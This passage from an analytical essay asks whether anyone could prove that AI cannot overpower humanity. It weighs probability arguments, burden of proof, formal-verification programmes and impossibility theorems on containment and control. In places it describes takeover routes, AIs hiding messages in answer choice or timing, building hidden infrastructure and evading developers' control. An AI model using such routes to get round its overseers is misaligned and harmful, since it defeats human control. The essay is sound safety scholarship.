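2. that AI comes to understand fully how it works;
3. it succeeds in making itself superintelligent;
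4. the superintelligence starts to consume resources, by accident or out of malice;
5. people fail to pull the plug.

Winfield concluded that the risk, which depends on five steps, was "not impossible" but "improbable". If each step has a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the overall chance is about 3 per cent. At 80 per cent per step it is about 33 per cent, and at 95 per cent it is about 77 per cent. The number of steps is therefore very little help in judging the risk without an estimate of how likely each one is.

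Splitting an event into steps can make almost anything seem unlikely, because people hesitate to give any single step a probability close to 100 per cent. In August 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination and gave him an even chance at each, which comes to about 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination the next year. This doesn't prove the estimate wrong, since events with a 2 per cent chance do happen, but Silver later criticised his own reasoning. A candidate who has survived three stages has probably shown strengths that will help with the fourth.

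The steps towards a takeover may be linked in a similar way. A commenter on Shermer's column argues that the first two are practically one, since it would be hard to stop an AI of human ability from learning how it works. More generally, the steps are linked because nobody knows how difficult the whole process is. Suppose it is equally likely to be easy, with a 90 per cent chance of each step happening, or hard, with a 10 per cent chance of each. Each step then has a 50 per cent chance on average, but the chance of all five happening is about 30 per cent, roughly ten times the result of multiplying the averages together. Nearly all of that 30 per cent comes from the possibility that the process is easy.

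Links between the steps can also lower the total probability. If the arrival of human-level AI frightened people into taking precautions that cut the chance of each later step to 20 per cent, the total would fall below 0.1 per cent.

Winfield's list also describes only one route. An attack by many copies of a human-level system, as Karnofsky imagines, would not need the second or third step. Three independent routes with a 3 per cent chance each would give a combined chance of about 9 per cent, though real routes would overlap.

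People who take the danger seriously use the same arithmetic. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divides the path to a permanent loss of human power by 2070 into six steps. He gives them probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 per cent, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. The product is about 5 per cent, though he later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. He and Winfield might agree that a takeover is improbable and still disagree about how much effort to put into preventing it.

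The many-steps argument multiplies the estimated probabilities of the steps a takeover would require. The product is zero only if one of the estimates is zero, so the argument can't show by itself that a takeover is impossible.

### A chance of exactly zero

The difference between a very small probability and zero matters because of how evidence changes beliefs. The rule is Bayes' theorem. For a hypothesis H and some evidence E,

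P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E).

P(H) is the prior, the probability a person gives the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. If the prior is zero, the right-hand side is zero no matter how well the hypothesis predicts the evidence.

Suppose somebody gives a hypothesis a chance of one in a million, then sees evidence that is 1,000 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The chance rises to about 1 in 1,000. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength raises it to about 50 per cent. Somebody who starts at zero stays at zero, however many such pieces of evidence they see.

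The statistician Dennis Lindley advised people to reserve probabilities of zero and one for statements that are logically false or true. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to think it possible that they might be mistaken. The rule applies to someone who is certain that AI cannot overpower humanity, and equally to someone who is certain that AI will destroy it.

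By "0 per cent", Huang may well have meant a chance too small to bother with, as people often do. He told Ezra Klein that people should "be evidence based, be scientific", which nobody can do if they start from a literal zero. He also objected to Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI causes societal collapse, saying that a number isn't scientific just because a scientist gives it. That is fair, and Hinton himself has called such estimates a "wild guess". But nobody has the evidence to calculate zero either. Hinton makes this point in Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026), saying that no one can accurately calculate the risks of a technology that has never existed before.

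### Heads in the sand

Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* describes a related way of dismissing machine intelligence. The "heads in the sand" objection, as he called it, holds that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they can't. Turing thought that people seldom put it so openly, but that it affects most who think about the subject. He suspected it was especially strong among intellectuals, because they value thinking more than others do and are more inclined to base their belief in human superiority on it. He didn't consider the objection substantial enough to need refuting, and suggested that consolation would be more appropriate.

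The objection confuses how unwelcome a conclusion is with how likely it is to be true. Huang comes close to this mistake when he calls Hinton's predictions "hurtful" and says they could scare young people away from college. That may be a good reason to speak carefully in public, but a prediction can be hurtful and correct. Turing's diagnosis doesn't refute the sceptics. Some people may deny the danger because they can't bear it, but others have looked at the arguments and found them weak.

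Many AI researchers regard the danger as a real possibility. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. About two thirds still thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

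These numbers should be read with caution. Only about 15 per cent of the people invited took part, and knowing how to build AI is different from knowing how to forecast its effects. The answers also aren't fully consistent. The median rose to 10 per cent when the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control AI, although this is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. Different respondents saw the two wordings, so chance may explain some of the gap, but the pattern resembles the mistake about Poland. The survey also predates the incidents of 2026, which may have changed people's minds in either direction.

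Good forecasters have given much lower figures. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. The two groups stayed far apart after months of exchanging arguments. These estimates show that many informed people don't regard the danger as mere fiction, though they don't establish its true probability.

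### Who has to prove it

Sceptics often say that the burden of proof lies with whoever raises the alarm. Bertrand Russell's example is a china teapot orbiting the Sun, too small for any telescope to detect. Nobody has to believe in the teapot just because it can't be disproved. The argument is a fair reply to someone who says only that a takeover is conceivable. It works less well against someone who describes how a takeover could happen and points to AI systems that have already evaded their developers' control, because nobody can offer anything similar for the teapot.

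It is more reasonable to ask everyone for evidence in proportion to what they assert. Coxon's sentence was about what AI developers believe, so evidence about their beliefs would support it. A person who says that AI *will* kill everyone by 2030 would need far more evidence than anyone has. A sceptic who finds the case for a takeover unproven needs far less evidence than one who says a takeover can never happen, which is as strong a claim as saying that doom is certain. Huang's claim about 2030 is easier to defend than the claim that a takeover can never happen. Evidence that AI systems lack an ability needed for a takeover, and are unlikely to gain it within four years, would support a very low probability, though not zero.

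People also have to decide what to do before anyone has proved whether AI could take over. Who bears the burden of proof depends on which mistake people consider worse. A court acquits a defendant unless the prosecution proves guilt, but an aviation regulator grounds a new airliner until its manufacturer shows that it is safe. Huang wants governments to regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" rather than hypothetical harm, and compares AI to cars, which became safer as the technology advanced. That is sensible as long as people survive the early failures and can still correct them, but after a successful takeover they could not.

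Hinton argues that even a relatively small chance of extinction deserves serious attention because extinction is irreversible. This can't apply to every chance, however small, or people would have to prepare for every disaster anyone could imagine. The person giving the warning must therefore show that the danger stands out from other imaginable disasters. Once they have, anyone who wants the public to ignore it must do more than call it science fiction.

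## What a proof of impossibility would have to state

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes a 2008 warning by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute: "It is an enormously strong statement to say that you *cannot* do a thing." Such a statement covers every approach that anyone has thought of or ever will think of. Yudkowsky's examples are the claims that people cannot build a heavier-than-air flying machine, get useful energy from nuclear reactions or fly to the Moon.

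Yudkowsky was criticising people who say that nobody can build a *friendly* AI because a powerful enough system would rewrite its own code to escape any constraint. Yampolskiy himself argues that people can't fully control advanced AI. But the warning applies equally to people who claim that AI cannot overpower humanity, because their claim covers every machine and every plan a machine might follow, just as the claim that people cannot control AI covers every method of control. Failing to prove either claim does not help prove the other.

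Yampolskiy also cites Yudkowsky's distinction between two uses of "impossible". It can mean that somebody has a mathematical proof from stated axioms, or just "I can't see any way to do that". Not seeing a way is some evidence of impossibility, especially after a serious search like the one Vermeer's team made at RAND. But only a proof covers approaches that nobody has imagined, and only if its axioms are true. The computer scientist Richard Lipton, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, complains that people who write impossibility proofs are often careless about which methods the proofs cover. If somebody proves that no method of a certain type can solve a problem, Lipton advises looking hard at methods of other types.

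### What the claim has to specify

Nobody can prove the bare sentence "AI cannot overpower humanity", because it doesn't settle what would count as a counterexample. A provable version has to specify:

- *The class of systems*, which might be every possible computer or one trained model with its software.
- *The environments*, meaning what the machine can reach and what else is in the world, such as networks, robots and other AI systems.
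- *The meaning of "overpowered"*, as a condition that is definitely true or false in every situation the proof considers.
- *The time span*, which might be a year, a century or forever.
- *The permitted human responses*, including what people are able to do, how quickly they do it and how often they fail.

If these are too broad, the claim is false. For example, the environments might include one in which a government has connected the machine to its nuclear weapons and ordered it to rule.

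*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known programme for proofs of roughly this kind. It proposes equipping an AI system with a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then checks whether the system meets the specification in that model.

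In the formal definition, a policy maps everything the system has observed and done to the probabilities of its next actions. The world model maps each state and action to a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification gives each pair of policy and world model a score between 0 and 1. A guarantee for one system requires an acceptable score only for that system's policy, but an impossibility claim would require one for every policy in the class.

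### One strategy for every system, or one for each

A proof that each system in the class would lose to some human strategy is weaker than a proof that one human strategy would defeat them all. If *s* stands for a system and *h* for a human strategy, the weaker claim has the form ∀*s* ∃*h* and the stronger has the form ∃*h* ∀*s*.

In rock, paper, scissors, every move loses to some other move, but no move beats all the others. Having a winning reply to each move doesn't help a player who must choose at the same time as the opponent. A player who sees the opponent's move first has one strategy that always wins, which is to play whatever beats it. Similarly, people could combine many defences into one strategy if they could tell in time which system they were facing. This would fail against a system that behaved exactly like a harmless one until it was too late to stop it.

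Even a strategy that defeats every AI system shows only that people *could* prevent a takeover, because they would still have to adopt it and stick to it. A proof that AI can't overpower humanity whatever people do would be stronger, but it is hardly a realistic goal, since people could give a machine every weapon and password it would need. Any believable proof will therefore include an assumption about how people behave.

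### A proof about a very small world

A toy example shows what a successful proof looks like. On each turn, a machine gains at most 1 unit of some resource, such as computing power. On every third turn, after the machine's gain, people remove up to 3 units. The machine starts with nothing and overpowers people if it ever holds 6 units.

The machine never can, because it never holds more than 3 units. It holds at most 2 units by the end of the second turn and at most 3 on the third. People then remove everything it has, so the same limits apply to every later set of three turns.

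No step of this proof depends on what the machine wants or how clever it is. It may hoard, wait or gain units at random, and the limit still holds. The proof therefore covers every machine in the class, including those that nobody has designed. But a small change in any of the premises is enough to reverse the result:

| Premises | Units held after each turn's gain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gains 1, people remove 3 | 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, … | Never more than 3 |
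| Gains 2, people remove 3 | 2, 4, 6 | Reaches 6 on turn 3 |
| Gains 1, people remove 2 | 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 3, 4, 5, 4, 5, 6 | Reaches 6 on turn 12 |
| Gains 1, people miss the first removal | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Reaches 6 on turn 6 |

The original proof is still valid because it covers only machines that gain at most 1 unit and people who reliably remove 3. Logic alone cannot show whether real machines and people fit that description, because that is a question of fact.

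### Defining "overpowered"

In the toy example, "overpowered" means holding 6 units. A proof about the real world would have to specify what to measure and how much of it counts as overpowering humanity. Bales's three losses would need different measures, since a machine could leave people well fed and still give them orders.

Yampolskiy quotes the economist Joshua Gans, who says a control problem arises when an AI and the person who switches it on have different interests, the AI is more powerful, and it wants more resources than are held by agents no stronger than that person. This definition is precise enough to prove theorems about, but it assumes that all agents can be ranked by strength. Tarsney's example suggests that such a ranking is often impossible, because a bank and a laboratory, for instance, are useful for different things.

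Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition of harm that a specification might use. It gives every outcome a score between 0 and 1 and sets a default score for what people could normally expect. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and a different event would have led to a better one. Suppose the default is 0.7, and a machine takes control of a power company, leading to an outcome that scores 0.5. If leaving the company alone would have led to a score of 0.7, the takeover caused harm. Dalrymple and colleagues call this definition a starting point and admit that applying it to a complex world would be challenging.

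If the default is reset each year, a rule can permit a large loss in small steps. Suppose a rule forbids AI from reducing people's share of important decisions to more than 3 percentage points below last year's level. If the share falls by 2 points every year, it falls by 50 points in 25 years without anyone breaking the rule. A default fixed at today's level would forbid this slow loss, but also changes that people had good reasons to welcome.

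Dalrymple and colleagues warn that an easier-to-measure substitute for what people care about may match it in normal conditions but stop matching it once a capable system optimises for the substitute. For example, if a proof showed only that people would have a working off switch, the system could still persuade everyone not to use it.

### Modelling people and institutions

The toy example treats humanity as a single agent that removes 3 units on schedule. In reality, a removal would involve engineers, companies, courts and governments with different information and interests. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both understandable and highly accurate, and point out that such a model would itself be an AGI. They suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to work for all of them, so the modeller has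 to rule out some behaviours but doesn't have to predict which of the others people will choose.

Choosing the set is still difficult. If it includes even one missed removal, the claim in the toy example is false, because the machine reaches 6 units three turns later. Spare capacity would help. If people could remove up to 6 units, and the machine needed 7 to overpower them, they could miss one removal and recover at the next. The proof would then hold for any number of missed removals, provided that people never missed two in a row. Somebody would still have to prove that condition, and a machine that can cause one missed removal may be able to cause two in a row.

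A machine that talks to people could also change how they behave. Nora Ammann, one of the 17 authors, proposes a limit on this in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The verifier would accept an answer only with a proof that it is correct and that no other answer is. The machine could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit, so it couldn't hide a message by choosing among correct answers.

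A reader of Ammann's post suggests assuming that people can't be manipulated with fewer than some number of bits, and limiting their use of the machine to stay below that number. The reader admits that nobody knows the right number, and that the time the machine takes to answer could also carry a message. Thirty bits can distinguish about a billion messages. Another reader asks how much economically valuable work consists of questions with a single provable answer. The share may well be small, and it wouldn't include ordinary conversation.

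### Keeping the class fixed

Yampolskiy notes that people can verify a fixed program for playing noughts and crosses from its source code and control it completely. A system that learns is harder to verify because it may not stay within the class that the proof covers. In the toy example, a machine that gains 1 unit per turn for 30 turns and then learns to gain 2 will reach 6 units on turn 33. Giving it a better tool could have the same effect.

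The proof can also fail if machines combine, even if none of them changes. Two machines that each gain 1 unit per turn together hold 6 units on turn 3, even if people are ready to take 3 from each. Yampolskiy discusses replacing a single all-powerful AI with many narrow ones, which would be easier to control individually, but notes that together they might act as an AGI. He also quotes Gans's suggestion that an AI could itself face a control problem if it switched on a more powerful AI.

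If the class were defined to include everything a machine ever learns, acquires, builds or joins, the arithmetic would be just as easy, but "at most 1 unit per turn" would become a forecast about all those future developments. That forecast is much harder to justify than a measurement of one machine today.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues are optimistic about overcoming many of these difficulties, at least for particular systems. They argue that a world model doesn't have to be exact as long as it accounts for its own uncertainty. For example, the premise that a machine gains "at most 1 unit" is true whether the machine gains 1 unit, half a unit or nothing.

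They also show how to allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each step, and a proof covers *n* steps, then the guarantee holds in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

If the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of error per day, the minimum probability that the system behaves safely is about 69 per cent over one year but less than 3 per cent over ten. If the chance is one in a million per day, the minimum is about 96 per cent over a century. The true probability may be higher, since a system may behave safely even where the model is wrong. But for any fixed error rate above zero, the minimum approaches zero as the time span grows, so this method can't prove that a system will stay safe forever. One proposal is to verify a system for a limited period and then check it again. Meanwhile, a monitor would check for signs that the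 model was wrong and switch to a simpler backup system if it found any.

One reply to the objection that the world is too chaotic to model is that the feared AI systems would themselves have to carry out complicated plans reliably. If the world is predictable enough for that, the reply goes, it must be possible to model it well enough to keep people safe. This argument is weaker than it seems, because a system can carry out a plan by repeatedly correcting its course, without an accurate long-range forecast. A proof also needs a broader model than an attacker does, since it has to cover every route to power and an attacker needs to understand only one.

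The argument about finding proofs is more convincing. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking. People could therefore let an AI they didn't trust search for the proof, and accept only a proof that passed the check.

The paper also predicts useful partial successes, such as AI chips that provably stop working after a set time or outside a permitted area, and remote kill switches that provably work. None of these would prove that AI can't overpower humanity. But a proven limit on computing power could support a premise about how fast a machine gains resources, and a proven kill switch could support a premise about what people can take away from it.

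### Dickson's objections and the replies

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that formal verification won't produce strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term, mainly because mathematical proofs are about symbols and the danger is in the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a tool called PropCheck to verify that the lander's software was free of certain kinds of internal bugs, but they proved nothing about parachutes, dust or broken transistors. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50 per cent to about 40.

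Dickson adds that no engineered system comes with a formal guarantee about its physical behaviour. Martinez Suñe replies that the proposal doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero, because a specification can allow a small probability of harm. This correction is fair and makes the programme more plausible, but it also makes the programme less useful for proving that AI *cannot* overpower humanity, since a proof that the chance is below 1 per cent leaves the possibility open.

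The sharpest disagreement is about biology. Dalrymple and colleagues want machines that make DNA to come with a proof that they won't produce dangerous sequences. Dickson thinks such a proof would require simulating the effects of a virus on a whole human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the AI safety researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds says proofs of this kind would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

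Ammann answers that nobody needs to simulate a body to show that a virus can't infect people. It would be enough to check each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but she accepts that for the sake of caution. Steve Omohundro, another of the 17 authors, makes the simpler suggestion that the machine should make only sequences on a list that a safety board has approved.

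Omohundro's suggestion avoids most of the biology, because the proof only has to show that the machine follows the list. People would still have to decide what belongs on it. Ammann's test is more ambitious, but an assumption cautious enough to be true may be too loose to prove anything. In the toy example, people who know only that the machine gains at most 2 units per turn can't prove that they are safe, even if it actually gains only 1. A commenter under Ammann's post, evidently Hatfield-Dodds, calls the claim that such useful approximations are feasible "risible". He describes the whole programme as "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration.

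He also complains that when advocates discuss whether the method is feasible, they restrict it to narrow, well-understood fields, but when they explain why it matters, they say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. Ammann openly limits the method to AI systems that can't yet discover and exploit new physical principles. She thinks it suits power grids and supply chains, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. These limits matter for a proof of impossibility because an AI trying to take over would probably exploit individual people, and a claim about all machines would have to include the most capable ones.

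Verification looks most promising for software, but secure software isn't necessarily harmless. In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one reader agrees that programmers could prove a great deal about their own program's behavior. Proving that it will never trigger an unknown bug in a database on somebody else's server is much harder, because the specification would have to describe every way the rest of the world can break. Omohundro says his aim is to protect infrastructure from AI attacks, and that engineers only have to verify programs they have designed for verification, not arbitrary ones.

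Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine they are using is the one the proof describes. A machine could have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and a person using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine running it. Ammann suggests cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware. These would help, but the user would still have to trust the hardware, or a proof about it.

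AI has become much better at finding proofs, as the Lean-checked results that OpenAI released in October 2026 show, and this supports the optimists on one point. Dickson had granted that AI would improve at proofs but expected it to help little with modelling and specification before superintelligence. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that AI coding agents could make formal verification practical on a large scale, though verification wouldn't eliminate every risk.

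Specification has been harder. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents and finds that translations from ordinary language into formal rules are usually well formed but often have the wrong meaning. For example, a translation of "get approval before paying" might require approval at some point but allow it to come after the payment. A valid proof based on that rule would give false confidence. Monitoring agents as they run is the only approach in the survey with demonstrated use in real products, and its guarantees cover one step or a few.

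ARIA, the British research agency that funds Dalrymple's programme, has also changed direction. ARIA (2025) says it abandoned the selection process for one part of the programme and widened another from the control of physical systems to areas that include software and hardware verification. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA now emphasises cybersecurity and attributes the change to rapid progress in AI. The change moves the work towards the field where Dickson thought formal methods were most useful, though it isn't an admission that he was right.

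Verified software would not constrain a machine built outside the protected system. When a reader raised the scenario of an AI building its own hidden infrastructure underground, Omohundro called the problem "potentially huge". He said his designs for lasting safety require all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure. A proof based on those designs would need the premise that no AI runs on anything else.

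## Theorems about what programs can and cannot be shown to do

A proof that AI cannot overpower humanity would have to establish how certain computer programs behave. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no general method can answer certain questions about programs, however fast the computer. Some researchers conclude from this that nobody can contain or control advanced AI. If they are right, such a proof is hopeless and people have more to fear from AI.

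### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs stop and others run forever. Running a program can confirm that it stops, but no amount of waiting can confirm that it never will. Suppose a program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that there is no such number. Nobody has proved him right or wrong, so nobody knows whether this program stops.

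Turing proved that no program can settle such questions in general. In a modern version of his argument, suppose somebody has written a program H that correctly answers, for any program and any input, whether the program would stop. A programmer could then use H to build another program, D, which works like this:

1. D receives the text of some program P.
2. It runs H to find out whether P would stop if P received its own text as input.
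3. If H answers "stops", D loops forever. If H answers "runs forever", D stops.

When D is run on its own text, it runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist. The halting problem is therefore undecidable, meaning that no single procedure answers it correctly for every program. Any procedure fails on infinitely many cases, but *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) notes that an algorithm may still answer correctly for some.

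In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. For example, no checker can determine, for every program, whether it ever prints the digit 1. If one could, it would also solve the halting problem. To find out whether program T stops on input I, one could write a new program that silently runs T on I and then prints 1. The new program prints 1 exactly when T stops, so the checker's answer would show whether T stops. The same argument works for any property that depends only on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others lack.

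Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting.

### Will this program harm humans?

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applies the same reasoning to harm. It grants that someone might be able to write perfect rules, in a programming language, for containing a superintelligence. Applying the rules would require a function Harm(R, D), which decides whether program R would harm people when given data D about the world. A second function would then run R only if the answer was no.

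The proof that Harm cannot exist uses a program called HaltHarm. It runs some program T on an input I, in isolation, and then carries out an explicit instruction called HarmHumans. HaltHarm harms people exactly when T stops, so anyone who had Harm could solve the halting problem.

The theorem is correct, and it implies that no procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will harm people. It does not rule out verifying a particular program, or a class of programs that engineers have designed to be easy to verify.

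The theorem alone doesn't establish the conclusion in the title. Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable only if some strategy blocks it when it would do harm *and lets it run otherwise*. In their example, a checker could prevent all harm by refusing every program whose text includes HarmHumans. This wouldn't be containment in their sense, because it would also block harmless runs in which T never stops, but people who mainly wanted to avoid a catastrophe might accept it. A cautious checker is much harder to write for the real world, which has no labelled instruction for harm, and it might reject nearly everything useful. That difficulty comes from describing harm and would remain even if the halting problem were solvable.

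Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligence could simulate any Turing machine, and infer that nobody can compute whether it will do harm. But a program with this ability can be easy to check. Here is one:

1. Read the text of any program and any input for it.
2. Simulate that program on that input without displaying anything.
3. If the simulation stops, print 0.

This program can simulate every Turing machine, and no general method can determine whether it will reach the third step. Yet it never prints 1, whatever its input, because its only printing instruction prints 0. A program can therefore be as powerful as any other, in the sense used in computability theory, and still have limits that anyone can verify.

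They reject restricting the class of programs because a superintelligence would be written in a Turing-complete language, one that can express any computation, and would take the state of the world as input. But some programs written in such languages can be verified. The operating-system kernel seL4 is written in C, which is Turing-complete, and in 2009 its developers completed a machine-checked proof that the code meets its specification. The enormous range of inputs is a more serious problem, though it didn't matter for the program above.

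They illustrate the difficulty with a competition to find the simple Turing machine that runs longest before stopping. The best known machine with five states stopped after 47,176,870 steps, but about 40 others hadn't stopped and nobody had proved that they never would. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining case without a general method, using a proof that a computer checked, and the old record stood. The participants needed several different methods, and no set of methods will work for machines of every size.

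### The claim that nobody can control advanced AI

Yampolskiy argues the other side, that people can never fully control advanced AI. He illustrates four kinds of control with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control it doesn't wait for an order, and might take the passenger to the gym because exercise would do them good.

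His proof against explicit control uses the order "Disobey!" Whether a machine obeys or disobeys this order, it has disobeyed, so no machine can follow every order. But neither can a soldier or a dog, because the order contradicts itself. The argument doesn't show that a machine would ignore "Stop!", the order that would matter most in a takeover.

Under delegated control, people have handed over the decisions, so no theorem is needed to show that they aren't in charge. Yampolskiy treats the other two kinds as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control. He demands 100 per cent certainty because he thinks partial safety isn't enough when humanity's existence is at stake. Many people share this view of how much risk is acceptable, but failing to reach certainty is different from losing control. Yampolskiy also grants that a compromise could produce a very beneficial system with only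 limited risk.

Yampolskiy adds theorems from control theory, including Ashby's law of requisite variety. If ten different disturbances can affect a system and its regulator has only two responses, the regulator can't reduce the possible outcomes to fewer than five. Yampolskiy argues that people have too few responses to control a superintelligence. But the minimum of five depends on the assumption that different disturbances lead to different outcomes whenever the response is the same. A roof keeps out rain, hail and snow with a single response. To apply the law to AI, one would have to show that no single human response could block many different AI actions, and the law itself doesn't show this.

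Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, survey dozens of impossibility theorems. Their table lists the uncontrollability of AI as proven, but not rigorously, and only "under degenerate conditions". Yampolskiy also relies on a theorem that a regulator must contain a model of the system it regulates. They note that this holds only for the best possible regulators, and that a sufficiently good one need not be optimal. They conclude that deductive results rule out 100 per cent guarantees of security, which is a much weaker claim than that AI will escape control.

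Yao (2025) goes further in *The Alignment Trap*, calling safe AI through machine learning a logical contradiction. Yao argues that developers use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for behaving well, but that they would need such a list to provide adequate examples of safe behaviour. Like the argument from the number of possible conversations, this assumes that a learner can't extend a rule beyond the examples it was given.

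Five mathematical arguments are supposed to confirm the contradiction. One is that safe settings of a neural network have "measure zero", meaning that a randomly chosen setting has zero probability of being safe. Yao's sketch of the proof relies on the claim that a small change can always turn a safe network into an unsafe one. A counterexample is a network with a single adjustable weight *w*, which multiplies inputs between 0 and 1, where outputs above 1 count as unsafe. Every weight from 0 to 1 is safe, and a weight of 0.5 remains safe after a small enough change. An arbitrarily small increase can make the network unsafe only at the boundary, where *w* = 1. That single point has measure zero, but the set of safe weights does not, because it includes the whole interval from 0 to 1. In Yao's own simulation, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372 per cent) fell below the chosen threshold for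 hazard, which fits this example better than it fits the theorem.

Another of the five arguments is that verifying safety is coNP-complete, meaning it is as hard as checking that a logical formula is true whatever values its variables take. The obstacle is time, not undecidability, as with the learning problem that van Rooij and colleagues studied. Typical cases may be easier, but Yao argues that a capable AI would seek out the worst ones. That may well be true of inputs, but the hard cases in the theorem are programs. Designers can choose a program that is easy to verify if they are willing to give up some of what other programs can do.

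Yao's paper ends with a choice between limiting capability, accepting risk that nobody can eliminate, and finding new methods. Its ending describes the results as "not a declaration of impossibility", which is more accurate than its opening.

### Building systems from proven parts

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, meaning that its outputs always satisfy a stated test. They reply that engineers can instead start with components they have proved to have the desired property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it.

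In arithmetic, for example, adding and multiplying even numbers always gives an even number, so nobody has to check the infinitely many such calculations individually. Whether the result keeps a property of the parts depends as much on the rules for combining them as on the parts themselves. Addition doesn't preserve the property "no greater than 10", since 8 and 7 both have it but their sum, 15, does not.

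Melo and colleagues apply this to ordinary neural networks. Each layer performs a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a network with a fixed number of layers always finishes. An input of *L* bits has 2ᴸ possible values, and a computer could in principle test them all. For 20 bits, this takes about a million tests, but a black-and-white image of only 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, which allows far too many inputs to test. Melo and colleagues therefore distinguish what a computer can decide in principle from what it can decide in practice.

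They also say that if a system is guaranteed to halt, its other properties become decidable. This is true for inputs of a fixed length, as in their example, but not in general. For example, a program could take a number *n*, run T on I for *n* steps, and print 1 if T has halted by then and 0 if it hasn't. This program always halts, but it prints 1 for some *n* exactly when T eventually halts, so a general method for deciding whether such programs ever print 1 would again solve the halting problem.

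A language model with limited input and output length meets the condition for a single answer, but an agent that calls the model repeatedly may not, because the loop need not end. Melo and colleagues propose forcing the whole system to reach a final state after a set number of steps, which means giving up open-ended tasks. They acknowledge that halting doesn't make a system safe, and that defining the test for acceptable outputs may be the hardest part. Current AI models satisfy some of the paper's conditions, but developers haven't built them from parts with proofs about harm.

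Gumbau Mezquita replies that a proof about one finite system does not cover whatever the system becomes when it rewrites itself. No algorithm can determine, for all such systems, whether a safety property will survive the next change. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped evolving can have a lasting guarantee, and that such a system is no longer general.

The first claim is another consequence of Rice's theorem, but the conclusion is too strong. A program might be free to rewrite any part of itself except its last step, which doubles a whole number and prints it. Its behaviour may keep changing forever, but it will never print an odd number. Gumbau Mezquita could answer that protecting the last step restricts how the system can evolve. That is true, but undecidability doesn't settle how much useful ability the restriction removes.

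The undecidability theorems therefore support neither side. Whether a particular program would overpower people under stated conditions is a fact about that program, even if no general method can determine it. Showing that AI will escape, or that it cannot, requires an argument about the programs people might actually build.

### An agent with no use for power outside its room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) gives a proof about an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) and presents it as an exception to instrumental convergence.

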